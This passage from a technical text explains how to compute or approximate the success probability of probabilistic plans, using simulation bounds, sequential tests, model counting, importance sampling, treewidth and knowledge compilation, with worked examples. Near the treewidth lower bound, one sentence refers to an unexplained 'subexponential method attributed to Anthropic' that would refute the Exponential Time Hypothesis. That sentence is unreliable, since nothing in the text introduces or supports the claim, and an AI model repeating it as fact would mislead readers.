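The plan meets a deadline of 8 with probability 25/1024, or about 2.4%. Only five totals are possible in this example because many combinations of durations add up to the same total, but a sequence of n tasks with two possible durations each can have 2^n different totals.

Using average task durations can underestimate even the expected duration of a plan with parallel tasks. Each task takes 3.25 units on average, so this method gives 3.25 + 3 × 3.25 = 13. The expected duration is 13.5625, because the slower of the parallel tasks a and b takes 3.8125 units on average.

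Cohen and colleagues prove that computing the expected duration is NP-hard for trees that contain both sequence and parallel nodes, although it is easy for plans with only one kind. The four-cost example shows why the mixture matters. Suppose the costs are delays in a sequence, and a task of fixed length 15 runs in parallel with it. The expected duration of the whole is then 15 plus the expected overrun above 15, or 16.6875. With a fixed task of length 16, it is 17.3125. The increase of 0.625 is the probability that the sequence takes at most 15, so the two expected durations give the probability of meeting that deadline.

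Cohen and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the answer in polynomial time without random sampling. It works up the tree and keeps a short list of possible durations at each node. An operation called Trim shortens a list. It goes through the durations in increasing order, removes consecutive ones as long as their combined probability is at most ε, and adds that probability to the last duration it kept. A trimmed list has at most 1/ε + 1 entries.

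Trimming makes some outcomes look faster than they are, so it can only raise the estimated probability of meeting a deadline, and by at most ε each time. These errors add up over a sequence of tasks. To keep the total error over fifty tasks to at most 0.01, we can set ε to 0.0002 and keep at most 5,001 entries after each step. Going through the durations in decreasing order gives an underestimate instead, so the true probability must lie between the two estimates. In tests on task networks from the literature, the errors were much smaller than the guaranteed limit, and the algorithm did better than both sampling and exact computation in accuracy and running time.

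An additive error of this kind can be much larger than the probability of a rare event. Trimming the five-task distribution with ε = 0.025 removes the duration 7 and moves its probability to the duration 4. This raises the estimated chance of finishing within 5 units from 1/1024 to 25/1024, which is within the guarantee but 25 times the true value.

The method also requires the plan to be a tree. In a general project network, one activity may have to finish before several others can start. Suppose c can start only after a and b, while d can start after b alone, and each of the four takes 1 or 2 days with equal probability. The part that ends with c finishes within 3 days with probability 5/8, and the part that ends with d with probability 3/4. Multiplying them gives 15/32, but the true probability that both finish in time is 1/2, because both parts are more likely to finish in time when b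 takes only 1 day.

We can find the right answer by treating the two possible durations of b separately. The probability that both parts finish in time is 3/4 if b takes 1 day and 1/4 if it takes 2 days. Each additional shared activity with two possible durations doubles the number of cases, even if every duration is a small whole number.

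## What simulation can and cannot establish

Working through a project's shared activities case by case soon becomes infeasible, but simulating the whole project once with random durations takes very little computation, as does simulating a plan once in a succinct domain. The share of simulated runs that reach the goal estimates the plan's success probability. Whether that estimate is good enough depends on how large an error the reviewer can accept and whether the error is additive or relative.

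### Additive error is cheap

Let p be the plan's true success probability and p̂ the share of successes in n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To get an estimate within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, it is therefore enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is ln(40)/0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445 runs. The plan dig, dig, erect succeeds with probability 0.4375, so at least 95% of simulations of this size would give an estimate between 0.4275 and 0.4475.

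| Error ε | Runs for δ = 5% | Runs for δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 726 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 72,544 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 7,254,329 |

Extra confidence costs little, but each extra decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many runs.

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. With a hundred variables and a fifty-step plan, each run sets 5,000 variables, so 18,445 runs set about 92 million. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds, even if the domain has 10^30 states. The plan can also be a program that bases each decision on everything that has happened so far, as long as it decides quickly.

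Simulation can estimate tail probabilities too. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality extends Hoeffding's bound to a whole distribution. The same 18,445 runs estimate the probability of staying within each possible budget, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.01 of the true value. In the earlier example with extra costs of 3, 5, 8 and 9, the total stays within 20 with probability 0.875 and within 22 with probability 0.9375. Both are more than 0.01 away from 0.9, so estimates this accurate would correctly identify 22 as the smallest budget that is enough with probability at least 0.9.

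Estimating an average takes more care than estimating a probability. Suppose a plan loses a billion euros with probability one in a million and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is 1,000 euros, but there is a 98% chance that none of 18,445 simulated runs would include the loss, which would make the estimate zero. Hoeffding's inequality applies to an average only if the quantity being averaged has known limits, and the error bound grows in proportion to the distance between them. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) investigates how to find such limits for a run's total reward and recommends the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality for estimating the expected reward.

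Statistical model checking uses random simulation to check properties of a probabilistic model. Budde and colleagues found that many tools for it use unsound statistics and give wrong results more often than their stated error rates. This can happen with the textbook confidence interval based on the normal distribution. If a plan fails with probability 1/1000, there is a 37% chance that a thousand runs contain no failure. The interval then runs from zero to zero and excludes the true failure probability, so a method that is supposed to be wrong 5% of the time is wrong at least 37% of the time.

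### Probabilities close to the threshold

An estimate with an additive error of 0.01 is enough to tell whether a plan beats its threshold θ only if the plan's success probability is far enough from θ. In the domain built from a formula with n variables, the answer can depend on a difference of 1/2^n, which takes about 4^n runs to detect. For n = 30, this is about 10^18 runs, which would take more than 30,000 years at a million runs per second. Trying all 2^30 (about a billion) assignments would be much faster.

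Statistical model checkers avoid this problem with an indifference region, a range around θ in which the user accepts either answer. The overview *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) describes two tests by Håkan Younes, who developed this approach with Reid Simmons. One fixes the number of runs in advance and accepts the plan if enough of them succeed. The other adapts Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which checks after every run whether to stop.

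Suppose the region extends from p₁ to p₀, with θ in between. After m runs with d successes, the sequential test calculates how much more likely this result would be if the success probability were p₀ than if it were p₁:

R = (p₀/p₁)^d × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))^(m−d).

With a 5% limit on the probability of each kind of wrong answer, the test accepts the plan when R reaches 19, rejects it when R falls to 1/19, and otherwise simulates another run.

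For θ = 1/2 and a region from 0.49 to 0.51, each success multiplies R by 0.51/0.49 and each failure divides R by the same number, so R depends only on the difference between successes and failures. The test accepts the plan when successes lead by 74 and rejects it when failures lead by 74.

| True success probability | Average number of runs | Chance of accepting the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5625 (dig, erect, erect) | 592 | almost 100% |
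| 0.51 | about 3,300 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 5,476 | 50% |
| 0.49 | about 3,300 | 5% |
| 0.4375 (dig, dig, erect) | 592 | almost 0% |

A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs about 6,800 runs in every case. The paper on the verification tool *SReach* (2014) states that the sequential test has the smallest average sample size of all sequential tests. This holds when the true probability is p₀ or p₁. If it lies between them, another test may need fewer runs on average. A particular sequential test may also take many more runs than average.

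The error limits apply only when the true probability lies outside the indifference region. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) therefore assumes that it does. A reviewer usually can't check this beforehand, so they should read "accepted" as "the success probability is probably above 0.49", which is often all they need to know. Getting this answer by simulation doesn't contradict the PP-completeness of plan evaluation, because the hard cases in that proof include probabilities inside any region of fixed width.

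### Failures too rare to observe

For a safety-critical plan, the highest acceptable failure probability may be one in a million. An estimate with an additive error of 0.01 is too imprecise to distinguish that from a failure probability of one in a thousand.

If the failure probability is at least q, then n independent runs contain no failure with probability at most (1 − q)^n. To certify a failure probability below q with 95% confidence, a reviewer needs enough failure-free runs to bring this below 0.05. For q = 10^-6, that takes

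n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10^-6) ≈ 2,995,731,

or about 3 million runs. At one second per run, they would take 35 days on a single processor. For a limit of one in a billion, they would take about 95 years.

A plan that meets the limit can still fail this test. If its true failure probability is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing three million runs without a failure, and if it is a tenth of the limit, a 74% chance. A reviewer who decides in advance to allow one failure needs about 4.7 million runs for the same confidence.

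These calculations give only an upper limit on the failure probability. Estimating the probability itself to within a fixed percentage takes many more runs. For a relative error ε, it is enough to have

n ≥ 4 ln(2/δ) / (ε²p).

For p = 10^-6, a relative error of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.5 billion runs. It also requires knowing something about p, the quantity being estimated. One way around this is to simulate until a set number of failures has occurred, but the simulation never stops if failure is impossible. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) points out that the required number of runs is finite only if the probability isn't zero, and that deciding whether it is zero is NP-hard.

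### Why relative error is hard in general

A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this difficulty in every domain unless NP-complete problems are much easier than specialists believe. A plan that takes the evaluate action once has a positive probability of success exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Any estimate within 10% of that probability must be zero if the formula is unsatisfiable and positive otherwise, so a fast algorithm that guaranteed such estimates would also decide satisfiability. The same is true if the allowed error is 50% or even 99%. A fast randomised algorithm that is usually right would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP.

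Estimating the probability of success can be hard even when we know that success is possible. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, Roth (1993) studied restricted kinds of formula, including some whose satisfiability can be decided in linear time. He proved that for most of them, even approximating the number of satisfying assignments is intractable.

We can see why by copying variables. Take the formula

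(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃).

Setting every variable to true satisfies the formula, so satisfiability is trivial. Finding the largest number of variables that can be false at once is harder. Here the answer is two, x₁ and x₃, but for long formulas of this kind the problem is NP-hard.

Now replace each variable with six copies, and each clause with 36 clauses, so that every copy of one variable is paired with every copy of the other. If any copy of x₁ is false, all the copies of x₂ must be true. A variable of the original formula that is false now corresponds to 63 settings of its copies, namely all those with at least one false copy. The five satisfying assignments of the original formula have zero, one, one, one and two false variables, so the new formula has

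1 + 3 × 63 + 63² = 4,159

satisfying assignments. If at most one variable could be false, there would be at most 8 × 63 = 504, and if all three could be, there would be at least 63³ = 250,047. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two therefore reveals that the answer is two. The same method works for a formula with n variables if we make n + 3 copies of each.

With so many copies, only a tiny share of assignments satisfies the formula when n is large, so the fast algorithms for fixed thresholds don't help.

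### Conditional probabilities

Reviewers also ask conditional questions, such as how likely a plan is to fail once an alarm has sounded. Simulation can estimate this probability by discarding the runs without an alarm. But if the alarm sounds in only one run in a million, getting 18,445 usable runs requires simulating about 18 billion.

For conditional probabilities, even additive error is hard to guarantee. Suppose a domain begins with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, an alarm sounds if a random assignment satisfies a formula with n variables. If it lands tails, the alarm sounds only if 2n further coins all land heads. Given an alarm, the probability that the first coin landed heads is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 1/(1 + 1/2^n) if it is satisfiable. For the three-variable formula F, which has four satisfying assignments, this probability is 32/33. With three or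 more variables, estimating the probability to within 0.4 would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

*An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) states that approximating a conditional probability in any sense is NP-hard, even with a single observed variable, for Bayesian networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Without such extreme values, sampling can work well. If every leaf of every decision tree in a domain has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, an alarm represented by one variable sounds in at least a tenth of all runs, and a goal represented by one variable has a probability of at least 0.1. An additive error of 0.01 in the goal's probability is then a relative error of at most 10%.

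Few safety models meet this condition, because their components are reliable and many of their rules are certain. The evaluate action doesn't meet it either, since its trees for the clauses contain only zeros and ones.

### Approximate counting with a satisfiability solver

Larry Stockmeyer proved in the 1980s that a randomised polynomial-time program can approximate the number of satisfying assignments to within any fixed relative error if it can call a satisfiability solver (an oracle for NP). A fast method for satisfiability would therefore make approximate counting fast too, but it is not known whether it would also make exact counting fast.

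*A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) presented ApproxMC, a practical program based on this idea. The program divides the assignments at random into cells, counts the satisfying assignments in one cell, and multiplies that count by the number of cells. It makes the cells with parity constraints. Each constraint applies to a random set of variables and requires either an even or an odd number of them to be true. On average, half of the satisfying assignments meet each constraint.

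In three of the four satisfying assignments of F, an even number of the variables x₁ and x₂ are true. A program that used this constraint would estimate 2 × 3 = 6. With "odd" instead of "even", it would estimate 2 × 1 = 2. The average of the two estimates, 4, is correct, but each estimate is poor because the cells are so small.

ApproxMC therefore aims for larger cells. *On Hashing-Based Approaches to Approximate DNF-Counting* (2017) describes the procedure, which in outline is:

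1. Choose a limit on the number of satisfying assignments in a cell, depending on the tolerance ε. If the whole formula has no more than this, count them exactly and stop.
2. Search for a number of parity constraints m that brings a random cell within the limit. The solver tests a cell by listing its satisfying assignments one at a time until there are no more or the limit is passed.
3. Multiply the number found in the cell by 2^m.
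4. Repeat with new random constraints and take the median of the estimates.

Suppose a formula with a hundred variables has 2^40 satisfying assignments. The corresponding plan succeeds with probability 1/2^60, so ordinary simulation would need about 10^18 runs to see one success. With 34 parity constraints, a cell contains about 64 satisfying assignments, which the solver can list.

The method works because the constraints place any two assignments in cells almost independently. If a cell contains μ satisfying assignments on average, the actual number typically differs from μ by at most √μ, a relative error of at most 1/√μ. The cell limit must therefore grow roughly as 1/ε². With the constants in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (2020), but without its extra allowance for shorter constraints, the limit is about 73 for ε = 0.8 and about 1,300 for ε = 0.1. The method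 is repeated 17 × log₂(3/δ) times, rounded up, which is 101 times for δ = 0.05.

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) states the guarantee that, if the true count is N, the estimate lies between N/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)N with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.8, that range is 56% to 180% of the true count, which is wide but still narrow enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a thousand.

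The search for m originally took a number of solver calls proportional to the number of variables n. A later version reduced this to the logarithm of n, but each call still takes exponential time in the worst case. The guarantee also depends on several internal parameters, and *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) notes that they interact in delicate ways.

The same tools apply to threshold questions. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) proposes leaving a gap between a low and a high threshold, much like an indifference region. Given an NP oracle, such questions can then be decided efficiently with bounded error.

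### When any one of several combinations causes failure

A polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a plan's failure probability to within a fixed percentage, without a solver, if the plan fails whenever at least one combination of faults on a list occurs. Fault trees, which engineers use to analyse accidents, often produce such lists. Written as a formula, the list is a disjunction of conjunctions, or disjunctive normal form (DNF). Deciding whether a DNF formula is satisfiable is trivial, which removes the earlier obstacle, but counting its satisfying assignments exactly is still #P-complete.

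Richard Karp and Michael Luby found the standard method. Suppose components A, B and C each fail with probability 1/1000, independently of one another, and the plan fails if A and B both fail or B and C both fail. Each pair fails with probability 10^-6. Adding the two gives 2 × 10^-6, which is slightly too high because it counts the case where all three fail twice. The algorithm estimates how much double counting there is:

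1. Pick one of the combinations at random, with probability proportional to its own probability of occurring. Here each pair is picked half the time.
2. Make every fault in that combination occur, and choose the state of the other components at random with their usual probabilities.
3. Count the trial if the chosen combination is the first on the list that has occurred.
4. Multiply the share of counted trials by the sum of the combinations' probabilities.

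Trials that start with A and B failed always count. Trials that start with B and C failed count unless A also fails, which has probability 0.001. The expected share of trials that count is (1 + 0.999)/2 = 0.9995, and multiplying it by 2 × 10^-6 gives 1.999 × 10^-6, the exact failure probability.

The simulation generates only runs in which the plan fails. With m combinations, at most m can lead to the same failure, and exactly one of those is first on the list. On average, therefore, at least 1/m of the trials count, however rare failure is.

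Karp, Luby and Neal Madras later published a faster version that tests one randomly chosen combination at a time instead of searching the list. *On the Approximability of Weighted Model Integration on DNF Structures* (2020) gives its number of trials as

8(1 + ε) × m × ln(2/δ) / ε².

With a list of a hundred combinations, estimating the probability of failure to within a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence takes about 325,000 trials. Ordinary simulation would need about 1.5 billion runs for the same accuracy if that probability is one in a million, and more if failure is rarer.

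*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) points out that the method works for any union of sets, not just for formulas, if a program can compute the size of each set, pick a random member and test membership. Researchers are still improving the algorithms for DNF formulas. The algorithm in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, 2026) stops evaluating a formula as soon as its value is clear, and uses the results so far to decide when to stop sampling.

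The method gives a good relative estimate of the probability that at least one combination occurs, but not of the probability that none does. A plan that must meet a long list of conditions fails if it violates any of them, so the algorithm can estimate its probability of failure to within 1% of the true value. This helps reviewers of reliable plans, because the estimate is accurate even when failure is rare. If a plan almost always fails, however, the estimate gives almost no information about its small chance of success.

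### Making rare failures more frequent

When there is no list of combinations, analysts can still use importance sampling. They raise the probabilities of the faults in the simulation, then correct for this by weighting each run by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose a plan fails only if six independent faults all occur, each with probability 1/10, so its failure probability is 10^-6. If we raise each fault's probability to 1/2 in the simulation, the plan fails in one simulated run out of 64 on average. We give each failed run a weight of (0.1/0.5)^6 = 0.000064 to correct for the change, and 0.000064/64 is again 10^-6. About 94,000 runs are enough for a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence.

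This assumes that the analyst has found all the important ways to fail. Suppose a single event with probability 10^-5 would also make the plan fail, but the analyst overlooks it and leaves its probability unchanged in the altered model. The true failure probability is then about 1.1 × 10^-5. There is a 39% chance that the event doesn't occur in any of the 94,000 runs, in which case the estimate is about 10^-6, eleven times too low, and nothing in the results suggests a problem. The risk is greater if the altered model makes an important route to failure rarer. If it gives some failure a probability of zero, that failure won't occur in any run, however many the analyst does.

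Splitting keeps the original probabilities and concentrates on the runs that come closest to failure. The analyst defines intermediate stages, simulates until some runs reach the next stage, and restarts many copies from the states they reached. If the six faults occur in order, the stages can be one fault, two faults and so on. Each stage is reached from the previous one with probability 1/10, and multiplying the six estimated stage probabilities gives an estimate of the failure probability. With 10,000 runs per stage, or 60,000 in all, the typical relative error is about 7%.

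Splitting works well only if failures build up gradually and the stages track how close a run is to failing. It doesn't help with a failure that happens in one step from normal operation. It can also go wrong if the runs that reach a stage most often are not the ones that go on to fail, because the copies then start from states that are unlikely to lead to failure. For the evaluate action, a partly completed assignment may be a poor guide to whether the formula will be true. Because relative approximation is hard, no efficient rule for choosing weights or stages can give a reliable estimate in every succinct domain, unless satisfiability has a fast randomised algorithm.

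### How planning competitions score planners

Organisers of planning competitions also rely on simulation. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes the 2004 contest, in which planners had to choose actions with uncertain effects. Plans had no standard format, and the organisers noted that even simple plans are hard to evaluate exactly, citing the 1998 paper by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk. They therefore ran a server that sent each planner the current state, received an action, and generated the next state at random. Each planner had 15 minutes per problem to complete 30 runs. On problems without action costs, the score was the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

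Thirty runs give only a rough estimate. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the estimate is within 0.25 of the true probability. One of the 2004 problems involved stacking blocks that might explode and destroy whatever was underneath. The best possible plan has to take two risks, each with a 0.7 probability of turning out safely, so it succeeds with probability 0.49. A plan that takes a third such risk succeeds with probability 0.343, but if each plan were run 30 times, the worse plan would still score higher about one time in ten.

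The rules from ICAPS (2011), the conference that hosts the competition, again set 30 trials per problem. The scoring formula can also cause problems. *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018* (Geißer, Speck and Keller, 2019) demonstrates flaws in the 2018 formula.

Under the rules of the International Planning Competition's *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track* (2023), the latest probabilistic contest on the organisers' list, each planner faced five problems in each of eight domains, with 50 random trials per problem. The score for a problem was based on the average reward over those trials. For a reward between 0 and 1, an average of 50 trials is within 0.19 of the true value with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with the same confidence would have taken 18,445 trials per problem, and the rules allowed up to two minutes for each trial.

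## Proofs that some structured models can be evaluated exactly

Many models have a structure that lets a reviewer compute a plan's exact success probability without simulation.

### Independent parts

Suppose a domain consists of thirty parts with ten Boolean variables each. Together they have 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90. If the parts never influence one another, we can track each one separately. One part has 2^10 = 1,024 states, so thirty tables with 30,720 entries in total replace one table with 2^300. Updating them after an action takes at most 30 × 1,024², or about 31 million, multiplications. At the end, we multiply the thirty success probabilities. If each is 0.999, all the parts succeed with probability 0.999^30, or about 0.970.

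A plan that can succeed despite some failures is also easy to evaluate. The probability that exactly one part fails is 30 × 0.001 × 0.999^29, or about 0.029, so at least 29 parts succeed with probability 0.9996.

This requires that the plan never choose an action for one part because of what happened in another. Whether the parts' probabilities can simply be multiplied also depends on the goal. In *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference*, Holtzen, Junges and colleagues (2021) consider n factories whose workers go on strike and return to work independently of the other factories, and ask how likely it is that all the factories are on strike on the same day within h days. The answer is a simple product only for h = 1. Suppose each of two factories is on strike with probability 1/2 each day, independently of other days. Over two days, each factory has a strike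 with probability 3/4, and the product is 9/16, but the probability that both are on strike on the same day is only 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16.

The factories' independence still reduces the work, because updating them one at a time takes only 4n transition probabilities, while a table for the joint state can contain 2^n different ones. For twenty factories, that is 80 numbers instead of about a million.

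### Variable elimination and treewidth

In most models the parts influence one another, but each variable depends directly on only a few others. Variable elimination uses this. We first unroll the plan into a Bayesian network with a separate copy of every variable for each step. Then we remove the variables one at a time by summing the probabilities over their values.

Take a machine that works at the start. At each step, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.9, and a broken one gets repaired with probability 0.5. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be its condition after one, two and three steps. The probability of x₃ is a sum over all combinations of x₁ and x₂, but we can move part of the sum inwards:

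P(x₃) = Σ over x₂ of P(x₃ | x₂) × [Σ over x₁ of P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₁)].

The inner sum removes x₁ and leaves a two-entry table for x₂. The probability that the machine works is 0.9 after one step, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 after two, and 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.844 after three. Each step takes four multiplications, so a thousand steps take about four thousand, even though there are 2^1000 possible sequences of machine conditions.

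The same method counts the satisfying assignments of a formula. In F = (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), no clause contains both x₂ and x₃, so for each value of x₁ we can count the permitted values of x₂ and x₃ separately and multiply the counts. Adding the products for x₁ true and x₁ false gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

In *Bucket elimination*, Dechter (1996) showed that many algorithms for Bayesian networks follow this scheme, and used a graph to bound how much computation it needs. The graph connects each variable to its parents (the variables it directly depends on) and connects those parents to one another. When we eliminate a variable, the new table covers all its remaining neighbours, so we connect those neighbours to one another too. The width of an elimination order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when we eliminate it. The treewidth of the graph is the smallest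 width of any order.

If the variables are Boolean, removing one with w neighbours means going through 2^(w+1) combinations of values. For n variables, the total is at most n × 2^(w+1), which is linear in n but exponential in w:

| Width w | Combinations for 1,000 variables |
|---|---|
| 1 (a chain) | 4,000 |
| 10 | about 2 million |
| 20 | about 2 billion |
| 50 | about 2 × 10^18 |

*A scheme for approximating probabilistic inference* (2013) points out that memory may run out before time does. At width 40, a single table can have about 10^12 entries and fill nearly nine terabytes.

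The order of elimination can greatly affect the size of the tables. Suppose there may be a storm, and thirty components survive or fail independently of one another once we know whether there was one. Eliminating the components first produces tables that cover only the storm, while eliminating the storm first produces a table that covers all thirty components and has more than a billion entries. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so programs usually look for a reasonably good one.

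### How unrolling creates correlations

A domain may look simple over a single step and still have an unrolled network with a large treewidth. Suppose a pump works with probability 1/2, and two tanks are each full after the next step if and only if the pump works. Whatever the tanks contained before, each is now full with probability 1/2. Both are full with probability 1/2 instead of the 1/4 they would have if they were independent, so we can no longer describe them with two separate tables.

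*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) includes an example in which all the variables start out independent and only a few of them influence each other directly. By the third step, every variable is correlated with every other, and no independence remains that would allow a smaller table. With a sensor reading at each step, this takes only two steps. According to the paper, independence is lost very early in any process that doesn't split into completely independent subprocesses. Computing the probabilities for later steps then requires a table of the whole state, with 2^v entries for v variables.

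For a short plan, another elimination order may avoid that table. Suppose a hundred binary components stand in a row, and each component's new value depends only on its own old value and its left neighbour's. The start state is known and the plan is a fixed sequence of five actions. Each component then has 2^5 = 32 possible histories after the start, and the probability of each history depends only on the left neighbour's history. We can therefore eliminate whole histories from left to right, as in a chain. This involves 32 × 32 pairs of histories for each pair of neighbours, or about 100,000 in total, while the components have 2^100 joint states. With fifty steps, each component would have 2^50 histories, and neither order would be feasible.

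Boyen and Koller propose approximating long processes by replacing the true distribution after every step with one that treats groups of variables as independent. They prove that the resulting errors stay bounded because a random transition shrinks the difference between two distributions. They measure this difference by relative entropy, which is zero when the distributions are the same. Each transition multiplies it by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the smallest overlap between the outcomes of any two states. For the machine above, the overlap is 0.5 for "works" and 0.1 for "broken", so γ = 0.6 and at most 40% of an earlier error remains after each step. If each approximation adds at most ε, the total error never exceeds ε/γ.

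This guarantee is much weaker when failures are permanent. If a working machine breaks with probability 0.001 and nobody repairs it, γ is only 0.001, and the limit on the error is a thousand times ε. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a reviewer estimating the probability of a rare, irreversible accident.

### A lower bound for large treewidth

Elimination is fast when the treewidth is small. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), proved a converse. They considered positive inference, the problem of deciding whether a given value of one variable has a probability above zero, given the observed values of some others. Let ‖B‖ be the number of bits that describe a network B, and let t be the treewidth of its graph G, in which parents are connected as above. Their Theorem 2 states:

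If there is a computable function f and an algorithm that decides positive inference for arbitrary networks in time

f(G) × ‖B‖^o(t / log t),

then the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

The notation o(t / log t) means an exponent that grows more slowly than t / log t. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the assumption that satisfiability with three-literal clauses takes time at least proportional to c^n for n variables, for some constant c greater than 1. It is stronger than P ≠ NP. If the claim about the subexponential method attributed to Anthropic is correct, the method would refute the hypothesis, and this lower bound would no longer be justified.

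The proof starts from constraint satisfaction, the problem of assigning values to variables so that certain pairs have permitted combinations. In the network, each variable's value is random, a node for each constraint tests whether it is satisfied, and a final node is true exactly when all the constraints are satisfied. In the paper's example, four variables can each take three values. Three of the 81 combinations satisfy all the constraints, so the final node is true with probability 1/27. In general, this probability is positive exactly when a solution exists.

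Kwisthout and colleagues combine the test results a few at a time, in an order that follows the structure of the original graph, which raises the treewidth by at most three. A single node with all the tests as its parents would connect them to one another and could raise the treewidth enormously. A modeller can use the same method to keep a long list of requirements from making a network harder to evaluate than necessary.

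The theorem allows variables with any number of values, and its proof depends on this. With Boolean variables, elimination takes time proportional to 2^t times the number of variables, and the factor f(G) could include the 2^t. But the Exponential Time Hypothesis also limits Boolean networks more directly. A formula with n variables gives a network whose treewidth t is at most slightly above n, so a method that took time 2^o(t) times a polynomial would solve three-literal satisfiability faster than the hypothesis allows.

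The bound applies to algorithms that accept every network. Kwisthout and colleagues note that an algorithm may still be fast on networks with some other special structure, but they leave open whether such structures exist. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) later classified the problem's difficulty by the number of variables and by a measure for directed graphs that is related to treewidth.

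Treewidth depends only on which variables are connected, not on how the rules combine them. Suppose a system fails if at least 50 of its 100 components fail. If one variable in the network depends directly on all the components, the treewidth is 100. Yet the probability is easy to compute by going through the components one by one and keeping track of how many have failed.

### Decision diagrams

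A decision diagram can take advantage of rules like this. Each node tests one variable and has two branches, each leading to another node or to an answer of true or false. In an ordered diagram, every path tests the variables in the same order.

Take a system of three components, A, B and C, that fails if at least two of them fail. With a, b and c standing for the components' failures, the system fails if

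(a or b) and (a or c) and (b or c).

To build the diagram, we fix one variable at a time and simplify. If a is true, "b or c" remains, and if a is false, "b and c" remains. We then fix b. When exactly one of a and b is true, only c remains, so both of these branches can lead to the same node.

Suppose A, B and C fail independently with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. We calculate each node's probability of leading to "true", from the bottom up:

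| Node | If the component fails | If it works | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | true | false | 0.3 |
| B, after A has failed | true | node C | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 |
| B, after A has worked | node C | false | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06 |
| A | upper B node | lower B node | 0.1 × 0.44 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.098 |

The system fails with probability 0.098. The calculation visits each node once, so the time it takes is proportional to the size of the diagram. For the system that fails when at least 50 of 100 components fail, 50 × 51 = 2,550 nodes are enough.

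A diagram's size can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the variables. Suppose a plan fails if both components in any of twenty pairs fail. A diagram that tests the components pair by pair needs forty nodes. A diagram that tests one component from each pair before any of their partners has to distinguish all 2^20 sets of failures among the first twenty, so it needs more than a million nodes.

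### Knowledge compilation

Building a decision diagram is an example of knowledge compilation, which means translating a formula once, perhaps with a lot of computation, into a form in which many questions about it can be answered quickly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen such forms by their size and by which questions can be answered with them in polynomial time.

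One structured model that can be evaluated exactly is deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF, which *On the tractable counting of theory models* introduced. It consists of nested "and" and "or" expressions with two restrictions. The parts of an "and" share no variables, so if the variables are independent, we can multiply the parts' probabilities. No two alternatives of an "or" can be true together, so we can add their probabilities. Ordered decision diagrams are a special case. Darwiche and Marquis show that d-DNNF can be much more compact than these diagrams, assuming that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse.

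An example in *A Counter-Example Based Approach to Probabilistic Conformant Planning* (Zhang, Grastien and Gretton, 2024) shows why the alternatives must exclude each other. A robot on a three-by-three grid doesn't know where it starts. Its plan fails if it starts in the right-hand column or the bottom row, which are independent events with probability 0.1 each. Adding these probabilities gives 0.2, which counts the shared corner twice. If we change the second alternative to "in the bottom row but not in the right-hand column", we get the correct probability, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

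The method works for whole plans as well. Huang's *COMPLAN* describes a planner that turns all possible actions and chance events over n steps into one formula and compiles it into d-DNNF. To evaluate a plan, the program sets the plan's actions to 1, all other actions to 0 and the chance events to their given probabilities. It then works up through the compiled formula, multiplying and adding, to get the plan's probability of success. In one example, a robot whose gripper may be wet has to paint a block and hold it with the gripper clean, and the plan "paint, pick up" succeeds with probability 0.7335. A reviewer could evaluate any other plan of the same length without compiling again.

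To search for the best plan, COMPLAN also needs an upper limit on what a partly chosen plan can achieve. It computes this limit by taking the larger value, instead of the sum, wherever the alternatives are actions it hasn't chosen yet. The limit can be too high because the calculation may assume that the planner chooses actions after seeing random outcomes. For the formula F, the limit can be 3/4 instead of 1/2, as in the earlier game where x₃ was set at random before the player chose x₁.

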